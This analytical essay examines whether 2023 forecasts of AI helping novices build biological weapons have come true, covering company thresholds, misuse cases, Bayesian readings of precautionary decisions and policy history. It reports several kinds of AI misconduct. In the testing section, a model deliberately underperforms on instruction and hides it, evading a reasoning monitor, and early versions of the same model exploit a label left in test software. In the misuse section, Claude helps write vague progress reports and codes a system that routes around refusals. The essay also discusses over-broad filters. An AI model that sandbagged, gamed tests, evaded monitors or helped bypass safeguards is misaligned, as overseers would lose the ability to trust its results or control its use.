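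OpenAI has kept to its more cautious wording. In July it treated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High, including the cheapest (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). In September it concluded that GPT-6 Astra should "precautionarily be treated as High" because the model exceeded the indicative marks on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. Two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI was considering dropping them. It also said that laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

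OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra was Critical, each asking the model to predict the results of laboratory experiments. Three of the tests were new and used unpublished data. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It came closest on the oldest test, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and did worst relative to the threshold on a new test, where its best version scored 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI described setting a threshold for each new test as "difficult". It chose the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them.

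OpenAI also retired two older tests, one of them partly because early versions of Astra had worked out something about the answers from a label left in the test software. Test results would also be misleading if a model deliberately did badly. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do so on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, and to hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. This shows what Astra can do when told to, but it is not evidence that Astra held back on the biological tests.

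A High rating also doesn't guarantee any particular level of protection. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, before its release and found that it refused 66 per cent of high-risk biological requests, whereas the best systems SecureBio had tested refused over 90 per cent. Sol answered 99 per cent of harmless requests properly, so it rarely obstructed ordinary biologists.

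### Criticism of the thresholds

Critics mostly complain that outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed a threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's "High" threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. If novices are the 20 million science and engineering graduates in Righetti's estimate, the two readings give 2,000 people and 20 million. Both fit the words "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and the difference between them is larger than almost any other uncertainty about the risk.

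OpenAI's numerical marks for individual tests make the decision look more exact than it is. Three of the marks are each based on a single strong expert's score, but the mark for tacit knowledge is 80 per cent, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answers. The 80th-percentile expert scored only 63 per cent on that test. Either figure is a defensible mark, but the choice affects the result, because every model OpenAI compared in July 2025 scored above 63 per cent and none scored above 80.

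In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its framework. The standard is also demanding for such a young industry, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so unattainable criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

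Some thresholds for other risks are more exact. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, list one from the AI company Magic, which is met if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. They want thresholds to be quantitative and to combine evidence about the attacker, the model and the likely harm. A biological equivalent would have to specify how many people of a given kind could complete the work, which the trials have struggled to measure.

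On 26 May 2026 Anthropic revised the wording of its CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' record of the change, *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, describes the old version as concerned with help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new version, a model crosses the threshold if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it looks like more than that, because a model can help a capable team a great deal without replacing such specialists. Two weeks later the company said that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2, which might have been harder to say under the old wording. There is a case for the revision, since nearly any good scientific tool helps an expert team, and a threshold that every useful model crosses would not distinguish the models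 that need extra protection.

Outsiders also can't verify the safeguards. *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's July 2025 release, pointed out that the company had not said whether it met its own High standard for security, and that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim to have met it.

The companies concede much of this. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It therefore proposes that developers make a detailed argument for each model's safety and that independent bodies judge it, though it acknowledges that people differ over what makes a good argument. OpenAI has kept replacing its tests and publishing the faults it finds in them. These replies reasonably explain why the thresholds are imprecise, but they leave the decision with the company that wants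 to release the model.

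## Recorded attempts at misuse

There is a small public record of possible attempts to use language models for biological or chemical weapons. It includes suspicious requests, research with possible military uses, and at least one alleged plot to poison people. No court or government appears to have publicly attributed a completed biological or chemical attack to help from AI.

Many of the most alarming suspicious requests came from people testing the models. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes more than a dozen conversations that scientists shared with the newspaper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its chatbot, said that it answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer who helped write the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, has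 kept testing the leading chatbots since then. The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail for anyone to cause harm, but Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who read them, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. None of the conversations involved an attacker, so they are evidence about the models and their safeguards rather than about attempts at misuse.

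### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the most detailed record of real users. It covers activity the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development". As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had published such evidence before. All the people involved were working scientists, and the company withheld their names, institutions and countries.

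| Research | Who was involved | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Giving new properties to a mosquito-borne virus | Apparently civilian virologists, for work at a military institute | Filters blocked the grant application; Claude later helped edit research write-ups |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution outside the US | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text over several weeks |
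| How a virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | A customer of an unauthorised reseller, for a state-linked laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms, with medicines as the stated aim | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue of venoms and software to design new molecules |
| Redesigning toxins by computer, largely for therapies | A researcher in a national programme | Helped with the research, and with progress reports that the researcher wanted kept vague |

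Anthropic wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." According to The Nightly's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, uncertainty about their aims was one reason the company did not name them. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* went further than Anthropic had, describing the models as "being used to develop biological weapons". The same article quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling each case "an incredibly nuanced situation".

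The scientists looked suspicious largely because they disguised their locations and reached Claude through resellers or false identities. A disguised location is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because Anthropic does not offer its models in the regions concerned and anyone there who wants to use Claude has to hide, whatever they are researching. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

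The mosquito-borne virus case is more worrying, because the planned work could have made the virus more dangerous and would have taken place at a military institute. But armies also study tropical diseases to protect their troops, and the vague progress reports could come from weapons work or from a researcher guarding unpublished results.

Anthropic points out that scientists may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. This is a good reason not to clear an institution because one of its scientists seems sincere. But by the same reasoning, almost any research on a dangerous disease might belong to a hidden programme, and no chatbot conversation could rule that out. Settling the question would take inspections of the institutions or intelligence about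 them.

The company banned the accounts it found and used the cases to improve its safeguards. After investigating the platform that served the virologists, it informed other AI developers and government authorities. The platform's operator regained access within days and later changed the service to send biological questions to more permissive models from other companies. The operator had presented this change as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code for it.

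In the venom and toxin cases, the biological filters let most of the work through, and Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on location. Anthropic built the filters to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these users were specialists working on new molecules, so the filters had worked as intended. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. It chose notable cases rather than typical ones, so they can't show how common such research is among its users.

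### Plots and prosecutions

The clearest public example of an alleged attacker using AI comes from India. In November 2025 police in Gujarat arrested a doctor and two other men and accused them of planning to poison people with ricin, a toxin from castor beans, on behalf of Islamic State. (The New York Times dates the arrest to August.) A lead investigator told the Times that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches that used AI, according to The Star. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the doctor had looked for information that was already online. Google said it didn't know enough to comment.

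Neither the investigator's statement nor OpenAI's reply shows whether the advice helped. Deccan Chronicle reported that the doctor told interrogators he had been researching ricin for 15 years, so his interest would have begun long before ChatGPT existed. Soon after the arrests, ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan* reported that investigators were still trying to find out how pure his product was and how the group meant to use it.

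India's National Investigation Agency charged the three men in May 2026. News On AIR's *NIA chargesheets doctor, 2 others in ISIS-linked bio-terror plot* (2026), a short report from the state broadcaster, says handlers abroad directed the group and does not mention AI. In another case that month, according to Small Wars Journal's *ChatGPT as a Bomb-Making Manual* (2026), the agency alleged that one of the men accused over a deadly car bombing at Delhi's Red Fort had used ChatGPT to research home-made rockets. The agency is evidently willing to mention AI when it thinks the matter important, but a short news report may omit much of a chargesheet, so the lack of any mention in the ricin report is only weak evidence that AI played no important part in that case.

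Some cases involve AI and poison but have little to do with weapons. In October 2025 police in North Carolina arrested a woman for attempted murder. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) reports that she allegedly used ChatGPT and other online tools to research lethal combinations of prescription drugs. A year later her husband sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had given her step-by-step details, according to PowerTalk 1460's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). If a court accepts this, it will matter for the company's legal responsibility. But spousal poisoning long predates chatbots, and the forecasts concerned attacks on many people with agents that are hard to make.

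There is more evidence of AI use in conventional violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists a man who asked ChatGPT about explosives before blowing up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025, and a Finnish teenager who spent months planning a school stabbing with a chatbot. These cases show that some violent people consult chatbots before they act. They are much weaker evidence about biological attacks, where the obstacles are different.

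Official statements about biological and chemical attacks have mostly been warnings rather than reports of actual cases. For example, DIGIT reports that Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, thinks terrorists could use a chatbot without working safeguards to learn how to make biological or chemical agents.

### Trained people and novices

Most forecasts of 2023 and 2024 were about people with little training, but the scientists in Anthropic's cases already had laboratories, colleagues and years of experience. Claude seems mainly to have saved them time. Anthropic estimated that Claude's help with the bird flu research was mostly clerical, partly because the researcher used only the company's weakest models. Claude's help with the grant application was more impressive, since the application was drafted in an hour and included the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments.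 But a laboratory equipped to handle such viruses could presumably have written one without AI, though more slowly.

The Indian doctor is closer to the person the forecasters had in mind. His medical degree would probably count as the "basic technical background" in Anthropic's lower threshold, though he was hardly an unskilled amateur. But ricin does not spread from person to person, and Amodei's testimony was about large-scale biological attacks. There seems to be no public record of a novice getting far towards such an attack with a model's help.

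Anthropic's report describes no novice attackers. That could be because novices rarely try, because the safeguards stop them, or because nobody has looked for them in the right way. Anthropic's 30-day search covered activity linked to state institutions, so it was likely to find professional scientists. An amateur who asked a few crude questions and gave up after a refusal would be unlikely to appear in a report on the year's most notable cases. But the company also suggests that openly malicious requests tend to come from less sophisticated people. If so, novices should be the easiest attackers to spot on its service, and their absence from the report is mildly reassuring.

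In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, 70 per cent of more than 100 national security specialists thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that they still saw the main threat as a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Amodei gave the same interval in 2023. The survey figure doesn't separate the specialists who thought the danger had already arrived from those who had postponed the forecast.

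### Why so few cases prove little

Biological attacks were rare before AI, so their absence is hard to interpret. The New York Times counts a few dozen since 1970, nearly all of them fairly small. If there were 40, or about 0.7 a year, and they occurred independently, the chance of a year with no attack would be about 50 per cent. If AI doubled the rate, the chance would fall to about 25 per cent. A single year without an attack would therefore be only weak evidence that AI had not doubled the rate.

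For the catastrophes that most concern forecasters, the record is even less informative. Righetti put the yearly chance of a lone attacker or very small group starting an epidemic at 0.15 per cent without an AI coach and about 1 per cent with one. The chance of no such epidemic in three years would be 99.6 per cent at the lower rate and 97 per cent at the higher one. Three years without an epidemic would therefore barely help distinguish the two rates, although the higher is more than six times the lower.

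A recorded case of AI use is also weak evidence that AI increases the danger. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 ricin plots and incidents since the late 1970s, a little under one a year. None caused mass casualties, generally because the product was crude. Once most people use chatbots, most ricin plotters will too, and police may find chatbot conversations in a new ricin case almost every year even if the answers make no difference. To show uplift, an investigator would have to establish what the suspect asked, whether the answers were correct, whether the suspect used them, and whether a search engine would have done as well. Nobody has published that information about the Indian case.

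Courts don't usually need to know how a defendant learned about a weapon. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged a man in Ohio with possessing ricin (Phillips, 2026, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*), and a jury can decide whether he had the toxin without knowing how he learned about it. Physical evidence may not show this either. Black Country Radio reports that British police found handwritten instructions for making a chemical weapon in the bag of a 21-year-old who was planning an attack, but a handwritten note does not by itself show whether the instructions came from a book, a website or a chatbot.

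Companies may have the conversations that police lack, but each sees only its own users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes in its introduction that people who misuse AI seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use different models for different stages. The virologists' platform used different models in this way, so Anthropic could see the questions that reached Claude but not the other models' answers. Alexe points out that when people run open models on private computers, no company has a record.

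Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI (2025) reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and summarised their activities as scams, hacking, covert influence and political control. The summary does not mention biological or chemical weapons, but it gives only examples, and a company might well keep a serious weapons case confidential during a police investigation. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that security agencies, too, often do not disclose how suspects used AI.

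The same article quotes an expert who told the British parliament that court filings increasingly include suspects' conversations with chatbots. Those filings could become much better evidence than a count of cases if specialists compare the chatbots' answers with what the suspect already knew and could have found elsewhere.

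## Do precautionary decisions confirm the forecasts?

Few attempts at misuse have been recorded, so people who think the warnings of 2023 came true can point instead to what developers did in 2025. In July 2023 Amodei gave the Senate a timeframe of two to three years for the danger he forecast. About two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each took extra precautions with a new model because they could no longer rule out that it would seriously help people with little training. On this argument, the precautions show that the forecast was right about the danger and roughly right about the date.

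The dates of the decisions fit Amodei's forecast well enough, but they would probably be much the same if the models gave novices no real help. His written range began on 25 July 2025, and two of the decisions came a little earlier, for Claude Opus 4 in May and ChatGPT Agent on 17 July. A danger that arrives slightly early doesn't count against a warning. But even without any real help to novices, a company with a cautious threshold was likely to reach it eventually, because models kept getting better at biology tests.

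On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected its coming models to reach its "High" level in biology, and a month later it treated one as High. It had already put early versions of the safeguards on models such as o3, which it still rated below High.

### What "cannot rule out" means

When a company says it cannot rule out a danger, it is describing the top of its range of estimates. Suppose its tests suggest that a model raises a novice's chance of success by between 0 and 15 percentage points, and the company considers 10 points unacceptable. It can't rule out an unacceptable increase, even though the most likely figure may be 5 points. A larger trial of the same model might narrow the range to between 3 and 7 points, and the company could then rule it out. Under a rule like Anthropic's in 2025, which required stronger safeguards in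 cases of doubt, imprecise tests lead to more safeguards, and a developer that ran no tests would have to apply them to every model.

Anthropic could clear Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 but not Opus 4 in May, and its planning trials suggest that the models had improved in between. That supports the direction of Amodei's forecast, but it doesn't show that a model could fill in all the missing pieces, which he thought might happen.

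Readers easily mistake a precaution for a finding. Semafor's 2025 headline, *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk*, left out the word "might", which appears in the article's first sentence. NTI treated OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT Agent as High as a precaution, praising the company for making it "even without definitive evidence of risk".

It can be rational for a company to add safeguards before the evidence is definite. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would cause an average of $1 billion of harm a year if it helps novices, and that safeguards costing $50 million a year would prevent half of that harm. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the chance that the model helps novices is above 10 per cent, because 10 per cent of $500 million is $50 million. An outsider who sees the company add them, and who trusts it to weigh costs this way, learns only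 that it put the chance above 10 per cent.

OpenAI reasoned similarly, though without numbers. It wrote that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be, and conceded that its assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. Its decision could have been right even if the model turned out not to help novices.

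Anthropic's firmer language in 2026 is better evidence, but the company qualifies it. In the summary of its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the model has reached the lower threshold, for known weapons. In the more detailed chapter, it writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold, and that its test results suggest the model "may cross" it. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long written virology tasks, just above the company's mark of 0.80. Biologists who worked with the model gave it a median rating of 2 on an uplift scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. One of the three chemists whose ratings Anthropic describes gave it 0. None of these results shows what a novice could do in a laboratory.

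Anthropic also says that once the relevant safeguards are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible use of staff time, but it makes each later decision less informative, because a company can keep safeguards it already has without examining closely whether the new model needs them.

### How much a decision should change the odds

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new model gives novices meaningful uplift, and then learns that its developer has decided to add safeguards. The developer is cautious, and would add them to 95 per cent of models that give such uplift and 60 per cent of models that do not. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would give uplift, and the developer would add safeguards to 285 of them. It would also add safeguards to 420 of the 700 that give none. Of the 705 models with added safeguards,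 285, or about 40 per cent, would give uplift. Learning of the decision should therefore raise the person's estimate from 30 to about 40 per cent.

The odds after the decision equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the two rates. Here the odds before are 3 to 7, or 0.43, and the ratio is 95 divided by 60, or 1.58. The new odds are therefore 0.68, a probability of 40 per cent. In every row of the table below, the developer acts in 95 per cent of cases with uplift, while the other two figures vary.

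| How often the developer acts when there is no uplift | Estimate if it was 10% before | Estimate if it was 30% before | Estimate if it was 60% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68% | 89% | 97% |
| 20% | 35% | 67% | 88% |
| 60% | 15% | 40% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 31% | 61% |

A precautionary decision is strong evidence only if the developer would rarely make it without cause. The table also shows why a sceptic and a believer can still disagree widely after the same announcement. With a false-alarm rate of 60 per cent, a sceptic who starts at a probability of 10 per cent ends at 15 per cent, and a believer who starts at 60 per cent ends at 70 per cent.

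A cautious developer's decision to leave safeguards off is much more informative than a decision to add them. In the original example, the developer leaves them off 15 of the 300 models that give uplift and 280 of the 700 that don't, so an unprotected model has only about a 5 per cent chance of giving uplift. If Anthropic's rule worked like this one, outsiders learned more about Sonnet 3.7 from its February decision than about Opus 4 from its May decision.

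Nobody outside the companies can work out the real rates. Stelling and colleagues found that the commitments in developers' safety frameworks were often too vague to predict what a company would do. The false-alarm rate was probably below 100 per cent, since Anthropic did not apply the stronger protections to Sonnet 3.7, and OpenAI rated o3 below High even though the model had outscored 94 per cent of the virologists tested. But there are reasons to think the rate was high. Under Anthropic's rule, doubt was grounds for applying the protections, and Anthropic had already done much of the work on them by the time it had to decide on Opus 4.

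Three companies acted within about three months, but their decisions were not independent. Developers use some of the same tests, consult some of the same specialists and read one another's announcements. If the decisions had been independent and each had the rates in the example, they would have multiplied the odds by 1.58 three times and raised an estimate of 30 per cent to 63 per cent. If the second and third companies were bound to follow the first, the estimate would rise only to 40 per cent, the same as after one decision.

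The developers also wrote the thresholds, and Anthropic was run by the man who had made the forecast. This needn't imply bad faith, since a person who expects a danger has good reason to set a sensitive threshold for it. But the forecast and the decision come partly from the same belief, so the decision can't fully confirm the forecast. Companies can also change their thresholds. Besides the change for novel weapons, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research.

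Treating Anthropic's decision as further evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice. The company based the decision partly on its planning trial, and it published the result. A reader who has already taken that result into account should not raise their estimate of the risk again because the company acted on it. The decision adds only what the company knew and did not publish, which in biology may be a fair amount. The published trials are a better guide to everything else, and they found large gains in written planning but no clear gain in completing laboratory work.

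### The charge that warnings serve the companies

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Axios, *New AI battle*, 2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry or firm bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks has since left the post, but he repeated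 the accusation in August 2026 (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

The suspicion predates this dispute. At the 2023 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, before Amodei spoke, Senator Hawley said he had no doubt AI would be good for the companies. He later asked Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for at least 10 per cent of the company. Amodei said that sounded broadly correct.

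Warnings can help the companies that give them. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and compulsory testing costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one. Some safeguards protect the company as well as the public. In its June 2026 announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic says it also diverts requests that seem designed to train a competing model on Claude's answers. Its stated reason is that someone might release such a copy without safeguards. This is a fair concern, but the measure also makes it harder for competitors to catch up with Anthropic. When OpenAI warned about biology in June 2025, it added that safety and security services would pay off for investors, and that it would help start-ups that provide them.

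Defenders of the companies reply that safeguards cost money and drive away users. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes the extra computing needed for the filters on Opus 4 as moderate. Fable 5's safeguards affected users more. Anthropic sent most questions about biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the same announcement it advertised that its own scientists had used the unrestricted version to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, so it was withholding a product many customers would have paid for. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields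 such as virology and toxicology.

These drawbacks are real but limited. Anthropic said at the launch that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions triggered any of the filters, including those for hacking. The safeguards also earn money because they let Anthropic sell the model to everyone, as the company acknowledges in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The cut in August suggests that most of what the filters had blocked did not need blocking, so their original breadth is not a reliable measure of the danger.

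In the worked example, the charge and the reply both concern how often a developer would act without cause. If alarm is profitable, the rate might be 80 per cent instead of 60, and the decision would raise an estimate of 30 per cent to only 34. If safeguards are costly enough to make companies reluctant, the rate might be 40 per cent, and the estimate would rise to 50. Even if Sacks were entirely right and the companies would have acted whatever their tests found, the estimate would stay at about 30, because the decision would not be evidence for or against the forecast.

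The charge also explains the companies' warnings better than their filters, since a company that wanted only publicity could have given the warnings without paying for filters. It doesn't explain why Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, professors without a model to sell, said similar things when they testified beside Amodei and asked for strict regulation too. Amodei himself told the senators that rigorous testing standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. A slowdown would have held back his company, though it would have held back its rivals as well. The critics have interests of their own. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation "a convenient line" for those who want AI development to go faster.

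### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

Amodei's written warning applied only if developers did not add appropriate safeguards, and by 2025 the leading developers had added some. The absence of an attack would therefore not be enough to show either that the warning was false or that it worked. When a bet has a condition that isn't met, the stakes are usually returned. Under the same rule, a forecast whose condition isn't met counts neither for nor against the forecaster, who gets no credit for having been cautious enough to add the condition.

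Anyone who claims that the safeguards prevented an attack would need separate evidence, such as records of people who sought a weapon, were refused and gave up. Anthropic's published cases of blocked or banned users don't provide it, because those users were working scientists whose intentions Anthropic could not establish.

The word "appropriate" causes another difficulty because nobody defined it in advance. If someone carried out an attack with help from a protected model, a supporter could say that the safeguards had not been appropriate, and if there was no such attack, the supporter could say that they had been. Amodei said that by July 2023 Anthropic had trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and built systems for finding abusive users, but he gave no standard for judging whether that was enough. Whether the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused only two thirds of high-risk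 biological requests in SecureBio's tests, were appropriate therefore depends on how one defines the word.

Excluding the protected models also leaves a misleading sample. Developers put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so the models without them tend to be weaker. Suppose ten models are in use and the nine best have effective filters. If the tenth never helps anyone build a weapon, that is little evidence of what the other nine would do without their filters.

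The condition matters only for the part of the forecast about the outside world. A forecaster can use it to answer the objection that nothing has happened, but not to dismiss the results of a trial in which people use a model with its safeguards removed.

### What open-weight models can show

Models with public weights are the obvious place to look for evidence of what happens without safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues note, users can remove the safeguards from these models. At the 2023 hearing, Bengio told senators that one immediate fix was to stop releasing the weights of large models, since anyone could cheaply adapt a model once its weights were public.

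A university could remove an open model's safeguards and give the model to novices doing harmless laboratory tasks, without asking the developer for a special version. The weights don't change, so another team could repeat the trial two years later with the same model and people more practised in using AI. If the model were about as capable as the leading closed models of the forecast period, the result would be direct evidence for or against Amodei's claim. The open models in the early studies, Llama 2 and Llama 3, are too old for such a test.

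Open models are less useful for showing whether anyone has been harmed or helped, because no company sees what people ask them in private. A long period without an attack would still be mildly reassuring, because nobody could attribute it to a developer's filters. It might mean that the models give little practical help, that few people want to use them this way, or that the obstacles outside the model are enough to prevent an attack.

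The length of that period depends on when an unprotected model first becomes capable enough. Suppose a closed model reaches a dangerous level in July 2025 and open models take a year to match it. Amodei's forecast about the ability would have come true at the early end of his range, but an attacker who couldn't get past the closed model's safeguards wouldn't have had the same help until July 2026. The lack of attacks during that year therefore shouldn't count against the forecast.

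Most specialised biological design tools, by contrast, have never had safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3 per cent had any. In another study, 23 per cent of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and about three fifths of those were fully open source. Someone who predicted that these tools would soon cause harm could not attribute its absence to built-in safeguards. However, most of the tools still need a skilled user, so their record is weak evidence for or against Amodei's warning that AI would widen the range of people able to mount an attack.

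## Policies built on the expectation of near-term uplift

Governments began to act on the forecasts before anyone had published a controlled study of uplift. On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. An international summit and a US executive order followed that autumn. In 2024, the federal government issued a rule on buying synthetic DNA, and California legislators considered a bill that would have made developers legally responsible for preventing catastrophes.

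Most of these measures have since lapsed or failed. The DNA rule has come back in a stricter form, under the same president who revoked the executive order behind it. It could survive the change of government partly because the case for checking DNA orders is about twenty years old and never depended on chatbots.

### Promises and a summit

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, and to look for biological, chemical and radiological risks, including whether a system made weapons easier to develop or acquire. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models. Eight more companies signed up in September.

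Nobody could enforce these commitments, and they set no level of danger at which a company had to withhold a model. They covered only models more powerful than those already on sale. A person could support them without believing Amodei's forecast, since testing was the way to find out whether it was true. The companies agreed to keep the commitments until laws on the same issues took effect. Congress has passed no such law, and in practice the companies' own safety frameworks have replaced them.

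On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not require its signatories to do anything. Britain's assessors had just forecast that tacit knowledge and the need for equipment would keep hindering attackers up to 2025, so the hosts were presumably worried mainly about later systems.

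The summit's most lasting product was research. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), which has since tested whether models help non-experts write laboratory protocols. The participating governments also backed the international report that Bengio leads. This work is useful whether or not the forecasts come true, but governments would probably have funded much less of it without the forecasts.

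### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. This time the legal text included the forecasts. The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. Its first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the definition, like Amodei's forecast, concerned what a model could do without them.

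Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, those had to include the results of any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This part of the order did not require companies to run such tests, and it did not let the government stop a release.

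The order initially required developers to report models whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³, a thousandth of that, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of pieces of training data. By this rule, a model with 10 billion parameters would cross the biological threshold after about 1.7 trillion pieces of sequence data. A language model of the same size would need about 1,700 trillion pieces of text to cross the general threshold, far more than any developer had, so only much larger models came close. ESM3, a protein model announced in June 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

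The lower threshold targeted biological design tools, which are usually much smaller than chatbots. The case for it therefore depended on Matheny's and Sandbrink's warnings about these tools, not on the forecasts about chatbots and novices. The choice of 10²³ is harder to defend, because the order gives no reason for the figure and the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

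The order also commissioned some of the missing evidence. It required the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons, and the Pentagon to pay for a study of AI and biosecurity by the National Academies. The government had made rules about marginal risk, the risk that AI adds, before settling how to evaluate it. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked what framework experts would use to evaluate the biological risk with and without AI tools.

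Senator Ted Cruz had called a draft of the order "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures", and business groups also objected. Donald Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting duty. The companies' reports were confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the government learned anything about weapons from them. In March, the National Academies' study found that no AI tool of the time could design a new virus from scratch. That finding was out of date by September, when researchers reported using a model to design viruses that infect bacteria.

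### SB 1047 and the laws that followed it

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have gone much further. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", and let the state's attorney general sue them. Its list of critical harms began with mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

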